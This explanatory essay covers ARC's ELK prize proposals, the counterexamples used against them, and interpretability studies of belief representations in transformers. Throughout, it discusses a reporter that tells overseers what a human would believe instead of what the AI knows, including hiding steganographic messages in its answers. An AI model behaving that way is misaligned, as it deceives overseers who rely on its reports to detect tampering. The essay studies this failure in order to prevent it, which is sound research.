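The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran the contest in January and February 2022. It offered $5,000 for any strategy that withstood all the existing counterexamples, which would force the breaker to assume something new. A promising strategy that ARC hadn't considered could win up to $50,000. *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. ARC was surprised by how good the proposals were and by how many resembled one another and ideas it had already explored.

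ARC gave honourable mentions to ideas it could defeat without a substantial new assumption. One was a reward for varied answers, which a simulator can earn by randomising. If the simulator is much simpler and faster than the translator, the randomised version is too. Other entrants wanted to detect a simulator by checking whether another model could use its internal workings to predict human behaviour. The breaker replies with an obfuscated simulator, whose code is so scrambled that nobody can adapt it to another task. The scrambling makes the simulator somewhat longer and slower, but the breaker can assume that it is still shorter and faster than the translator.

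ARC had to make further pessimistic assumptions about the nets to defeat the prizewinning proposals. It considered each family of proposals separately and didn't show that a single pair of nets could satisfy all the new assumptions. A combination of the winning ideas might therefore be harder to defeat than any one of them.

The most common winning idea, with 16 entries on ARC's list, was to reward the reporter for being useful to another AI. A second model might, for example, try to guess the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers, and honest answers would help it more than random ones. The breaker first replies that the reporter could hide messages in its choice of words, which is called steganography. Entrants dealt with this by allowing only short answers and checking them for consistency. ARC then had to assume that the reporter could hide its message in answers about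 facts the footage doesn't settle, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Excluding irrelevant questions would help, but when tampering is plausible, the footage doesn't settle whether it happened, so the reporter could hide the message in its answer to that question.

Sam Marks proposed requiring the reporter to be continuous, so that small changes in the world produce small changes in its answers. Suppose there is a series of thefts in which a screen goes up in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on. By the tenth attempt, the screen takes about two thousandths of a second and goes up between two frames. The translator's answers hardly change between the ninth attempt and the tenth, but the simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". However, a small change is hard to define. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting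 the word "not" changes its internal state only slightly, but the new state describes a very different world. The translator could then be less continuous than the simulator.

Several entrants wanted to limit how many of the predictor's variables the reporter could read. If the reporter chooses the variables as it goes, it can again stop once it has read enough to predict what the human will believe. If developers fix the selection in advance, it may omit facts the translator needs, because the predictor might store them in different places each time. Developers could also give each reporter a random selection, but any selection large enough for translation might also be large enough for simulation.

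Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and another entrant called "P", proposed compressing the predictor's state so that it could still be used to answer many questions but no longer revealed what the human would see. In principle, the best compression calculates the probability the human would assign to every possible set of answers and gives the most likely sets the shortest codes. This uses a human simulator, so it copies the human's mistakes. ARC wasn't sure anyone could compute such a code, since the obvious method lists every possible world. ARC agreed that compression made the bad reporter's job harder, and expected the best practical method to use something like honest translation in some places.

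Abram Demski's proposal tests whether the reporter's answers reflect cause and effect. Developers choose a different answer to some question, make the smallest change to the predictor's state that gets the reporter to give that answer, and rerun the rest of the predictor. A human then judges whether the reporter's other answers make sense. The breaker describes a reporter that decodes any change to one part of the predictor's state as a description of the imagined situation, then gives the answers a human would expect in that situation. Altering this code takes a smaller change than altering the predictor's actual model of the situation, so the developers end up altering the code, and the reporter passes.

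Another idea was to make the predictor depend on honest translation. Partway through a forecast, it would hand its picture of the world to a second AI that does inference in the human's net, and then use the results. A simulator gains nothing from this, because it has already done that inference. But the predictor might get more useful results by describing a fictional room with a computer in the corner that runs whatever calculation the predictor needs, and making everything that happens next depend on the output. The second AI would then do that calculation, and the description would have almost nothing to do with the real vault.

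Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and Beth Barnes with Nate Thomas proposed starting with a predictor so simple that translation is the easiest way to answer questions. Developers would then gradually make the predictor more complex and update the reporter at each stage, in the hope that a small update to an honest reporter would always be easier than a switch to simulation. Many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest. The breaker assumes that at some point the predictor acquires a completely different way of predicting, such as tracking gliders as well as cells. The new method may have little influence on the forecasts at first, but an honest reporter immediately needs a completely new way to translate it. Adding a simulator for that part could be easier, and whether the reporter answered honestly would then depend on which method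 the predictor had used.

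## When a mismatch story is plausible enough to count

ARC defeated the prizewinning proposals by making more and more pessimistic assumptions about the two nets. It could do this because a test case only has to be logically consistent and physically possible. Christiano and colleagues expect real models to reason in messier ways than a Bayes net does. But they hold that if a predictor could work like a Bayes net, however unlikely that is, a training strategy "is not allowed to fail" when one does. The breaker can also leave out details that don't affect what the reporter learns, such as who is president.

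ARC only requires the predictor in a counterexample to be possible, but the bad reporter has to be something that training might plausibly find. For example, a reporter could answer correctly unless the year is 2022, in which case it answers "banana". This reporter is not contradictory, and it fits the training data perfectly if all the data is from before 2022. Christiano and colleagues still avoid such counterexamples because they think realistic regularisation would get rid of them. The human simulator has no such arbitrary exception, since it follows the same rule on every input.

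### What the breaker has to show

The breaker must also show that the model gave a bad answer despite knowing better. Christiano and colleagues break this down into three claims:

- **The model understands the question.** It is enough if the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question that clarifies what the words mean.
- **The answer is unambiguously wrong.** The question should be about something concrete that people can easily understand, even if they couldn't follow the events that led to it. The case should also be a central example, which is why ARC would not reject a proposal over miasma.
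- **The model knows that the answer is wrong.** The clearest sign is that it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while denying that the event happened.

ARC doesn't expect a formal definition of knowledge until somebody solves the problem, so it uses seven informal criteria. Suppose a thief rigs the camera to show a diamond and then takes the real one. The owner asks whether anyone has tampered with the camera, and the reporter says no. The table applies ARC's criteria to this case.

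| Criterion | In the vault |
| --- | --- |
| The question is clearly about something in the real world, both here and in the relevant training examples | Whether somebody rigged the camera |
| The answer given and the better answer are very different | "No" and "yes" |
| The thing has observable effects that people roughly understand | A rigged camera shows a diamond even after a theft |
| The AI understands how people talk about the thing, and answers correctly when people can judge it correctly | It can predict what people would say about imaginary cases of tampering, and it reports obvious tampering |
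| The best output depends on the thing | The right forecast for a robbery depends on whether the camera works |
| Some feature of the AI's computation is robustly correlated with the thing, and this correlation lowers its loss | A variable that records tampering improves the forecasts |
| In this particular case, the same feature gives the AI a much lower loss than it would have if the reporter's answer were right | It forecasts a diamond, but a working camera would have shown an empty pedestal |

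A case that clearly meets all seven criteria is strong evidence against a proposal. But the criteria are not a definition, so the builder can still argue that the model didn't really know.

The last criterion makes the choice of question important. Suppose the owner asks whether the diamond is gone. In the three-variable net, a rigged camera shows a diamond with probability 1 whether or not there was a robbery. Once the predictor has inferred that the camera is rigged, predicting whether a theft follows doesn't improve its forecast. One critic made a similar point about a screen in front of the camera. If a model knows only what it uses to lower its loss, it may know nothing about what happens behind the screen. The breaker therefore has a stronger case when the question is about tampering, unless the theft later affects the footage.

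Christiano has said that ARC will have to argue about borderline cases someday, but that its existing counterexamples don't depend on them. He thinks that people who try to prove the problem is unsolvable often do rely on murky cases, in which it isn't clear that the model knows the answer.

### The simulation of every atom

Christiano tested imitative generalisation against a mismatch story that turned out to be impossible. Imitative generalisation scores an addition z to people's knowledge by adding the log of z's prior probability to a measure of how well people predict the data using z. In the story, the AI learns to model the world as atoms. It predicts what people will do by simulating their atoms, and gets the camera data by reading the bits off a simulated computer. It never has to learn which atoms make up a person or a diamond.

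Suppose z contains the laws of atoms and the method for reading the bits. People could add a dictionary of which arrangements of atoms are diamonds. The simulation already predicts the footage as well as possible, so the dictionary can't increase the second term. But people can't be certain the dictionary is right. If they give it a probability of 1 in 1,000, including it reduces the first term by log 1,000, or about 6.9. The search therefore leaves it out, and people get excellent forecasts but have no way to find the diamond in them.

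Christiano then noticed that no computer can run a detailed simulation of a scene that includes the computer. Suppose that storing the state of one atom takes at least one atom of hardware. If the scene contains N atoms and the computer is made of M of them, storing the scene takes at least N atoms, but the computer has only M, which is less than N. An AI that controls a vault will often have to include itself in the scene it simulates, because its actions affect what the camera shows.

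In the repaired story, the AI has to use shortcuts for some parts of the world, but its model could still be at a lower level than people are used to. More realistically, Christiano thought, the model could be simpler than a simulation of atoms but alien. People would again have a model that predicted the footage but that they couldn't connect to diamonds. He allowed that further contradictions might turn up, but after thinking about it for some time he believed this story could probably happen.

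The repaired story still has a good predictor with unfamiliar concepts, but it no longer guarantees that a dictionary would be useless. Unlike an exact simulation, a model that uses shortcuts makes errors, and what people know about diamonds and thieves might correct some of them. People would need the dictionary to apply that knowledge. If doing so raised the second term by more than 6.9, the search would keep the dictionary. The breaker now has to assume that the AI's shortcuts already capture nearly everything that human concepts could add.

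The breaker may also be unable to assume that the net has a short description, which the counterexample to the penalty on working with many predictors relies on. Christiano and colleagues say that a large net can have a short description only if it reuses the same parameters many times, as a net of atoms does. A patchwork of different shortcuts would not reuse parameters this way. The Game of Life example avoids the problem because the predictor's computer is not on the grid, but a real vault's AI is part of the world it predicts.

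The new story is also harder to check. Readers can picture a world of atoms and agree on where the diamond is, but Christiano didn't write out the alien model that replaced the atomic one.

### How much detail is enough

Christiano's test for a story is whether there is some plausible way to fill in all the details. One reader of his work thought this was too easy to pass, because the breaker could object to any proposal that nobody can fully control what a model learns or how it will behave in new circumstances. Christiano replied that a story has to describe how something bad happens.

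The reader then offered a template in which developers train a model but fail to consider some circumstance, C. The model learns a rule, H, that works in every circumstance they did consider but fails in C, and then C happens. The template fits almost any training method, and the reader thought it met Christiano's test.

Christiano answered that this was basically where he starts. He then asks what the model has learned and why following H in C would lead to disaster. He also looks for a different model that does better in training or is easier to learn, since training would then be unlikely to produce the bad one. If the details contradict each other, he backtracks. He can ask for more detail about any part of the story, but only a limited number of times, because nobody can specify a billion parameters one by one. Sometimes he settles for an argument that the details must exist, for example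 that a large enough model could certainly compute a particular thing.

The human simulator does much better on these questions than the bare template. H is "report what a human would conclude from the footage" and C is tampering that a human can't see. H fits the training data perfectly, and the reason it fails in C is obvious.

Christiano agreed that his test takes discretion, and the reader doubted they could reproduce his judgements. This is a weakness, because ARC wants its game to play the role in alignment that proof plays in theoretical fields. Christiano replies that computer scientists also work with loosely described hard cases, such as a graph made of two dense clusters joined by a couple of links. He concedes that their sense of what counts as a hard case is better grounded, because they could write out the whole graph and nobody could write out a whole world. But they rarely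 do write out the graph, and he thinks the difference is usually one of degree.

Christiano has also used the test against people more pessimistic than he is. In a later debate, a critic of ARC's approach argued that an AI's abilities might suddenly generalise far beyond its training, and that a reporter would then stop working. Christiano wanted to know what computation the AI would be doing and why the reporter would lose track of it. Without an answer, he found the argument too vague to use. Another participant objected that the test leaves out problems nobody can yet state concretely. Christiano said he was open to arguments that such a problem exists but hadn't seen one he found persuasive.

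### Does the recipe prove too much?

A breaker who can always enlarge the predictor's net or make the mismatch worse might be able to defeat every strategy, including one that would work on any AI that people ever build. One commenter compared ontology mismatch to the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which, roughly, no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. Machine learning works despite these theorems because real problems have regularities that learning methods can exploit. The reply was that researchers have seen learning methods generalise well in a great many cases, but have no comparable evidence that training finds the correct translation by default.

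ARC's rules also exclude the worlds that make those theorems true. The breaker may choose an awkward world only if the predictor does well in it. In a world with no regularities, the predictor would learn nothing, so there would be no knowledge to elicit. Christiano likewise rejects stories in which the model is too weak, such as one that can't use language or doesn't roughly understand what people want.

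The breaker doesn't always win outright either, since ARC could not rule out a dataset on which translation would be the fastest way to answer. But the story about atoms partly supports the objection, because Christiano found a contradiction, changed the story, and still concluded that imitative generalisation fails. If the breaker can escape every contradiction by making the story vaguer, the builder can never win by finding one.

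A fair rule would be to treat the repaired story as a new test case, in which the breaker has to defend every step that the repair affected. The builder can insist on this, because Christiano and colleagues say the builder may point out an important property of human learning that the toy setting leaves out and demand a test case that includes it. In the repaired story about atoms, the builder could ask for an example of an alien model whose errors human concepts wouldn't help to correct.

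### How large is "arbitrarily large"?

ARC says the correct translation may be arbitrarily complex. One researcher concluded that the problem must be intractable, presumably because any training process can search only up to some level of complexity. Christiano replied that he didn't think the translator could be arbitrarily complex *relative to the predictor*. It might always be, say, 0.1% as complex. Its complexity would then grow without limit as predictors grew, but learning the two together would not be much harder than learning the predictor alone.

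He had some hope of proving such a limit. If a predictor contains only information that it uses to lower its loss, the translator may not need to be more complex than the part of the predictor that lowers the loss, plus an amount that depends only on the human's net. A critic objected that many questions need further calculation. For example, a predictor might represent the diamond's location and the vault's boundaries, but the reporter would still have to calculate whether the diamond is inside the vault. Other questions could need arbitrarily long calculations. The critic also argued that the complexity is bounded for any finite list of questions, and that a vault's owner may need answers to only a few.

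Training can favor the human simulator even over a translator that is always small relative to the predictor. If the simulator always needs 10¹⁰ parameters and the translator needs 0.1% as many as the predictor, the translator is larger than the simulator once the predictor exceeds 10¹³ parameters.

| Predictor | Translator | Human simulator | Favoured by a penalty on size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
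| 10¹² | 10⁹ | 10¹⁰ | Translator |
| 10¹³ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ | Neither |
| 10¹⁴ | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁰ | Human simulator |

With these numbers, the breaker needs a finite predictor with more than 10¹³ parameters. The breaker can therefore reasonably say "arbitrarily large" in a finite world if it means "larger than the point at which this proposal fails" and a predictor of that size could exist. If the proposal failed only for predictors too large for any computer to store, the builder could dismiss the story for much the same reason that Christiano dismissed the simulation of every atom.

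The table also holds the human simulator's size fixed. If people use AI assistants to improve their own net, the simulator has to include those improvements to match their labels. Suppose the best net that people could understand were always 1% as large as the predictor's. The simulator would then always be about ten times as large as the translator, and a larger predictor would not help the breaker. The breaker therefore has to claim that human understanding falls further behind as predictors grow. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow from predictors' potential to be very large.

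The size at which a method fails would also matter to a developer. In what Christiano and colleagues call a caricature, a method works on Bayes nets with fewer than 10⁹ parameters. On a realistic, messy AI, it might keep working up to 10¹² parameters, because most of them don't describe a single model of the world. The method fails under the rules of the game either way, but a developer who never planned to build anything larger than 10¹² parameters might be happy to use it.

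### What would disqualify a story

Observations of existing networks can't disqualify a mismatch story by themselves. Even if researchers found familiar human concepts in every network they examined, somebody could still train one that uses unfamiliar concepts. To disqualify the story, the builder needs an argument, such as a proof that the story contradicts itself or that people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can.

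ARC's criteria for knowledge also limit how severe a mismatch can be. The breaker wants translation to be difficult, but some feature of the predictor's computation must still be robustly correlated with the thing being asked about. If no such feature exists, the predictor doesn't know the answer, so a wrong answer is not a failure to report what it knows. Showing that the feature exists is fairly easy for a net that models atoms or cells, but much harder for the messy mismatches that worry ARC most, because nobody can describe those in detail.

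The builder can also rule out a failure story by making an explicit assumption about the world. When all his proposals seem to fail, Christiano re-examines the failure stories and may adopt such an assumption if one of them contradicts something he knows about the world. His example is the strategy-stealing assumption, which he and his colleagues use to mean roughly that AI systems can keep people safe and gain influence on their behalf while people take their time to decide what they want. Christiano thinks anyone who adopts such an assumption should state it clearly and explain why a story that violates it is unrealistic enough to excuse the failure.

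The builder might respond to mismatch stories by assuming that a translator never needs more than, say, ten times as many parameters as the human's net. The strategy would then be safe only if the assumption held, but researchers could test the assumption by measuring how the number of parameters needed for translation changes as models grow. Christiano expects most alignment strategies to depend on some quantities that people have to measure. As he says, it matters a great deal whether a safe method needs 1.01 times as many resources as the unsafe one or 101 times as many.

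## Do trained networks reason as a Bayes net does?

Measurements of real networks can show how closely the toy setting resembles the systems people train, though they can't refute a worst-case story. Christiano and colleagues don't expect a close resemblance, because they expect a trained predictor to use simple heuristics and correlations, have different models for different situations, make some deductions, and perhaps learn while it runs. They still think that a training strategy that fails when the predictor is a Bayes net will probably fail on a messier predictor too.

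### From simple to messy reasoning

Christiano and colleagues think a messy predictor would probably still do something like inference in a Bayes net, alongside whatever else it did, so any solution would have to handle that part. They would also find it strange if a strategy produced an honest reporter for a realistic network but not for a Bayes net, since nothing about a Bayes net forces a reporter to lie and it is fairly clear what an honest one should do. An earlier version of their report covered other simple predictors, including one that makes deductions in propositional logic, and this made no real difference to the results. They are confident that their arguments extend to richer probabilistic models, and somewhat less confident about reasoners that don't use probabilities.

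One reader pointed out that researchers rarely use gradient descent to learn the structure of a Bayes net, because gradient descent suits quantities that vary smoothly and an arrow is either present or absent. ARC replied that nobody would be training the Bayes net itself. The net is a guess at what an ordinary neural network might be doing internally, and ARC did not consider it particularly realistic.

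ARC's argument is weakest if real networks have some useful structure that the toy net lacks, because a strategy that relies on that structure could work on the network but fail on the Bayes net. One possibility is redundancy. Suppose a network keeps three records of whether somebody tampered with the camera, and each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. A translator that goes by the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But the toy net's single tampering variable is already reliable, so the extra records only reduce errors that come from the network's messiness. They give the translator no new advantage over the human simulator.

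Redundancy might also make a translator easier to find. If 20 parts of the network each contain enough information for a translator, training has 20 chances to find one. But the network may represent the footage just as redundantly, and then there are also many ways to build a human simulator.

Distributed features seem more promising. A network's internal state is a long list of numbers, and researchers can often measure a concept with a weighted sum of them. The concept then corresponds to a direction in the space of possible states. A builder could allow only reporters that compute a weighted sum. If tampering has its own direction, the translator can report it this way. The human simulator has to multiply and rescale probabilities, which a weighted sum of the pixels can't generally do. The toy setting leaves this strategy out because its variables have values but no directions.

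The breaker can reply that the network might not store tampering along a single direction. That possibility is enough to win under the worst-case rules, but it doesn't establish how often the strategy would fail. The breaker can also reply that the network might have a direction for "the screen shows a diamond", which is close to what a labeller would believe, and that a weighted sum could read that direction instead. The strategy may not work, but it shows that real networks could be tidier than the toy net in some ways and messier in others.

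Messiness could also delay a method's failure. In ARC's caricature, a method works on messy networks with a thousand times as many parameters as the Bayes nets it can handle. This implies that the largest single model in a messy network takes up only a thousandth of it. If that model took up half the network, the method would handle only twice as many parameters, and the delay would hardly matter.

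Readers also asked why ARC models *people* as Bayes nets. ARC again appealed to the worst case: beings who reason with a Bayes net are possible, and nobody would want alignment to fail for them. One reader objected that if messier people make the problem no easier, the Bayes net can't be the worst case. ARC agreed that the breaker may bring in messier people once some strategy works for the simple ones. The builder may also use human abilities that the toy model leaves out, such as running experiments or judging whether a pattern of answers is plausible.

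Less consistent labellers could favour either the simulator or the translator. If a labeller's answers depend on how a question is worded, a simulator has to copy this quirk to match the labels, which makes it longer. But a translator that ignores the quirk will contradict some labels, and training will penalise it.

The assumption about the predictor is easier to test because it combines three properties that a network could have separately. A Bayes net updates its probabilities correctly when evidence arrives, it has distinct variables that a reporter could find and read, and it draws all its predictions from one joint distribution, so they can't contradict one another.

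### Updating on evidence

To test how networks update probabilities, researchers train small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on sequences from a source they designed. The source is usually a hidden Markov model, which amounts to a Bayes net that repeats over time. A hidden state changes at random from step to step, and each change produces a visible token. An ideal observer can't see the state but can use the tokens so far to work out how probable each possible state is. These probabilities are the observer's belief state.

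*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a source that repeatedly produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. An observer who doesn't initially know the position in this cycle updates as follows.

| Digits seen | Fixed 0 comes next | Fixed 1 comes next | Random digit comes next | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
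| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The last two rows give the same prediction for the next digit but different predictions for the one after it. The second of these digits is certain to be 0 after "0, 1" but has only a 25% chance of being 0 after "1, 0". A transformer is trained only to predict the next token, so one might expect it to ignore such differences.

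The researchers trained a transformer on a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. For every possible input they recorded the residual stream, the list of numbers (64 in this network) that a transformer passes from layer to layer. They looked for weighted sums of these numbers that matched the ideal observer's belief states, meaning its probabilities for the three hidden states. Plotted in a triangle, the belief states form a fractal, and the weighted sums reproduced it closely. The fractal emerged gradually over training, and it was still visible when the researchers fitted the sums on 20% of the inputs and tested them on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs before fitting, every point collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

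Another source produces two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, and the transformer represented them differently even though many give the same prediction for the next token. Distances between its internal representations closely matched distances between ideal belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but not distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). Shai and colleagues found this pattern only when they combined all the layers, and it was missing from the final layer. A reporter that read only the final layer might therefore miss tampering that did not change the next frame.

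A transformer can't follow Bayes' rule exactly as written, though. The rule processes tokens one at a time, starting each update from the result of the last, while an attention layer processes all the earlier tokens at once and adds up their contributions. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, give evidence that transformers do a partial form of Bayesian inference that fits these limits. When they modified the equations for ideal prediction to account for how attention works, the equations predicted details such as how much attention the network gives each earlier token. This is compatible with ARC's argument, since ARC already grants that a real predictor would have to approximate.

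A network can have a belief state without having any variable that people would recognise. According to the definition in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), a function b of the tokens so far is a belief state if

E[ f(future tokens) | b ] = E[ f(future tokens) | all tokens so far ]

for every bounded function f. In other words, b keeps everything in the past that helps to predict the future. The full list of past tokens meets this definition. So does a much more compact summary that leaves out anything with no effect on later observations, such as an untraceable theft behind a rigged camera.

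### Separate variables

A network might update correctly but keep everything in one undivided state. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Transformers learn factored representations*, using five sources running side by side. At each step the five outputs determine a single token out of 432, and nothing in the token shows that it has five parts. Each source has a three-dimensional state. A network that tracked every combination of states would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while one that tracked the sources separately would need 5 × 2 = 10.

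The trained network used about 10 dimensions. Eleven accounted for 95% of the variation in its internal state, whereas the undivided version would have needed 135. Larger networks with 480 dimensions gave much the same result, so the small number was not due to a lack of room. Each source also had its own part of the space. The five parts took up 14 dimensions when measured separately and 12 when measured together, so they barely overlapped. Recurrent networks, an older design, also separated the sources, though less cleanly.

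The sources can depend on one another's outputs, as in a Bayes net, as long as the dependencies form no loops. The separate version loses nothing if the hidden states are independent of one another given the observed tokens. To test what happens when this condition fails, the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, so the best beliefs about the five sources become correlated. At every noise level, the network still settled into about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, although this made its predictions worse. It stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise it later spread into extra dimensions and recovered some of the lost accuracy.

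In the three-variable vault, a picture of a diamond makes robbery and tampering dependent. A network could lose this dependence if it kept only the separate probability of each after seeing the picture.

| After a picture of a diamond | Full joint distribution | Separate probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robbery | 0.55% | 0.55% |
| Tampering | 5.52% | 5.52% |
| Robbery and tampering | 0.55% | 0.03% |
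| Robbery, after learning of tampering | 10% | 0.55% |

Each probability is correct on its own, but learning of the tampering no longer raises the predictor's probability of a robbery. A direct translator would honestly report that probability as 0.55%. This would be a failure of prediction, not of honesty, because no reporter can recover a connection that the predictor has discarded.

Shai and colleagues suspect that large models factor the world even more, since they have far too few dimensions to store every combination. If so, large models would resemble a Bayes net with many separate variables, which is encouraging for a translator that has to look up only a few of them. But two of the five sources in the experiment are more general than a hidden Markov model, and the numbers that best predict them need not be probabilities of anything. The network represented those sources as well as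 the others, so separate variables are not always about events.

*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to pairs of sources in which each one's output is the other's input. By the end of training, weighted sums of the transformer's final layer matched the ideal beliefs about both sources almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). The researchers then replaced the network's belief about one source with the belief it would have had after a different sequence, and left the other belief unchanged. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between the network's old predictions and those that Bayes' rule gives for the new combination. This is good evidence that the network uses these variables to make predictions, as ARC's criteria for knowledge require. However, the edits did not work well for every source the researchers tried.

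Hiding part of the system makes the variables harder to separate. When Ehrlich and colleagues removed the tokens of one of the two sources, the ideal belief state needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8, because those tokens had kept the two sets of beliefs separate. In the trained networks, the number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variation rose in all ten comparisons, from an average of 16 with all tokens visible to 27. A vault's camera also misses most of what happens in and around the building. Clean, separate variables are least likely when much is hidden, which is when elicitation matters most.

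The researchers also had an advantage over the vault's owner. They wrote the source, so they could calculate the right belief for every input and search for it. Ehrlich and colleagues regard finding beliefs without knowing the right ones in advance as the pivotal next step. They also prove that any joint process can be described as two sources in a feedback loop, and acknowledge that a process may divide into parts in several ways. Which division a transformer tends to learn is an open question. An owner could therefore find neatly separated variables that belong to a division no human would have chosen.

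Counting dimensions can also undercount features. A network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120° apart, and a method that counts dimensions would find only two features. When only one is active, the state's projection is 1 onto that feature's direction and −0.5 onto each of the others. When all three are equally active, they cancel out, and the state is the same as if none were. Shai and colleagues describe a different kind of overlap, in which similar situations lie close together *within* the space for a single source. A tool that looks for separate directions could mistake this one variable for many.

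Even a small mismatch in how people describe a system can affect what they find. Several groups have trained networks on move lists from Othello, a board game with black and white discs, and then searched the networks for a representation of the board. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that the results depend on whether researchers describe a disc by its colour or by whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is. A disc is black if it belongs to the player to move and that player is Black, or if it belongs to the opponent and the player to move is White. If a network stores ownership and turn along separate directions, no weighted sum of the two gives the colour, so the weighted-sum reporter that looked promising earlier cannot make even this simple translation.

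### Beliefs and other representations

In *Two challenges for ELK*, Derek Shiller asks how an owner who finds a variable that tracks the diamond would know that it records what the AI believes. An AI that guards a vault might also represent what the thief thinks is happening, what a security guard thinks, and what another, highly intelligent AI would conclude from the same sensors. In easy scenes all of these views agree, so a reporter could learn to read any of them.

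A reporter that reads the guard's beliefs makes much the same mistakes as a human simulator. But a training method that rules out human simulators might still accept a reporter that reads the imagined AI's conclusions, because those would nearly always be right and would go well beyond what a human could work out.

Shiller also imagines an AI made up of specialised parts, each with its own opinions, and an overall view that depends on all of them. He compares working out that view to predicting what the US Senate collectively believes. Asking Joe Manchin might have worked well for a while, because he was so often the deciding vote, but not after the balance of seats changed. A reporter could likewise learn to rely on one part that happened to be right throughout training.

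Shiller's other challenge concerns beliefs that the AI doesn't store explicitly. Viewers of a film often have to infer how much time passes between scenes. A reporter may likewise have to infer what a network believes, such as that the diamond is safe because the network contains no record of a theft. The danger is that the reporter will guess instead, like a student writing a book report after skipping some chapters. People can usually tell a fair inference from a bluff about a novel, but Shiller doesn't know how to tell them apart in a system that nobody understands.

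The Bayes net example obscures this problem because every variable has a probability and belongs to a single reasoner that uses all of them. In this respect, ARC seems right that messiness makes an honest reporter harder to train. *Still no lie detector for language models* (2025) treats whether language models have beliefs as an empirical question and rejects some philosophers' arguments that they can't.

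Edits like those Ehrlich and colleagues made could help with Shiller's first challenge. If researchers change a variable that records tampering, the forecast footage should change. If they change one that records what the guard believes, the forecast should change only through the guard's actions. This test would need enough cases in which the guard is wrong, and the researchers would have to know which forecast to expect.

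### One model or many

The experiments so far concern networks that learn one simple source. A predictor trained on the real world could instead have many partial models that disagree. Ehrlich and colleagues mention earlier studies in which researchers decoded a world model from a network but found that the model was incoherent or that the network did not maintain it.

Vafa and colleagues test for a coherent model by looking at what a network learns from a small amount of new data. They choose a set of states that the network might be tracking, such as the possible positions on an Othello board. They give each state a random label, 0 or 1, train the network on a few examples, and see how it labels the rest. They do this many times with different labels and measure two things:

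- how often two inputs that lead to the same state get the same label
- how often two inputs that lead to different states get different labels

A network that gave every input the same label would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second. A network that tracked the states perfectly would score 100% on the first and about 50% on the second, because two states often receive the same label by chance.

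The Othello networks tended to group positions by which moves were legal next rather than by the board itself, so they treated two different boards alike if the same moves were available. Networks that did better on the test also did better when the researchers retrained them for other tasks that depended on the state.

This appears to conflict with the experiment on random bits, in which the transformer kept apart belief states that gave the same next prediction, because the two methods measure different things. Shai and colleagues knew the ideal belief for every input and fitted a readout to it, while Vafa and colleagues gave the network a few examples and let it generalise. A distinction can be present in a network's internal state and still have little influence on what further training produces. A reporter trained on a limited set of human labels is closer to the setup Vafa and colleagues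 used.

In their best-known result, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits in many solar systems, and it accurately forecast the planets' positions, even in systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it further on a small dataset that gave the exact gravitational force at points along an orbit, but it predicted the force elsewhere poorly. When they searched for a formula that fitted these predictions, they found one that looked nothing like Newton's law and changed with the sample of solar systems. They conclude that the network had learned piecemeal heuristics.

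This experiment is a lot like training a reporter. The network predicts observations well, people provide correct labels for a variable that isn't among the observations, and the network has to generalise from those labels. Training produced neither a direct translator nor a human simulator. ARC's two reporters are both coherent, because each answers from a single model of the vault. In practice, training might produce a reporter whose errors follow no model, which would be useless but might be easier to detect. The comparison is imperfect, because the network may never have represented the force, in which case there was nothing to elicit.

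Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause and found that the network represented positions in space poorly. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. Neighbouring bins start out as unrelated to a network as distant ones, so it has to learn which are close together. Liu and colleagues tried to recover each bin's position from a weighted sum of the numbers representing it. The best match had an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Gravity depends on distance, and the network could not have calculated distances accurately from such imprecise positions.

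They studied the effect of the bins on a simpler problem, a single point moving back and forth. If D is the number of training tokens and V the number of bins, the error in the map was roughly

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33)

Keeping the map equally good when the number of bins doubles therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data. With 7,000 bins, adding data eventually brought little improvement, but cutting the number of bins to 128 improved the map greatly. So whether the network had a usable variable for position depended heavily on how its designers had formatted the data.

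Liu and colleagues then gave the network continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. With a long context, the network learned to fit an ellipse to all the previous positions and continue along it, much as Kepler described orbits. When they restricted the context to the most recent positions, the network represented forces instead, as Newton did.

The Keplerian network is a small and unusually clear case of ontology mismatch. It predicts well with a coherent model, but one in which force is not a variable. A translation exists, since Kepler's third law gives the sun's pull from the size of the orbit, a, and the time it takes, T:

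acceleration at distance r = GM / r², where GM = 4π²a³ / T²

A reporter would need to read a, T and r, then do this short calculation. So a test that looks only for Newton's variables can fail on a network that has a good model of its own. It doesn't follow that the original network had such a model, given its poor map and the inconsistent laws it produced.

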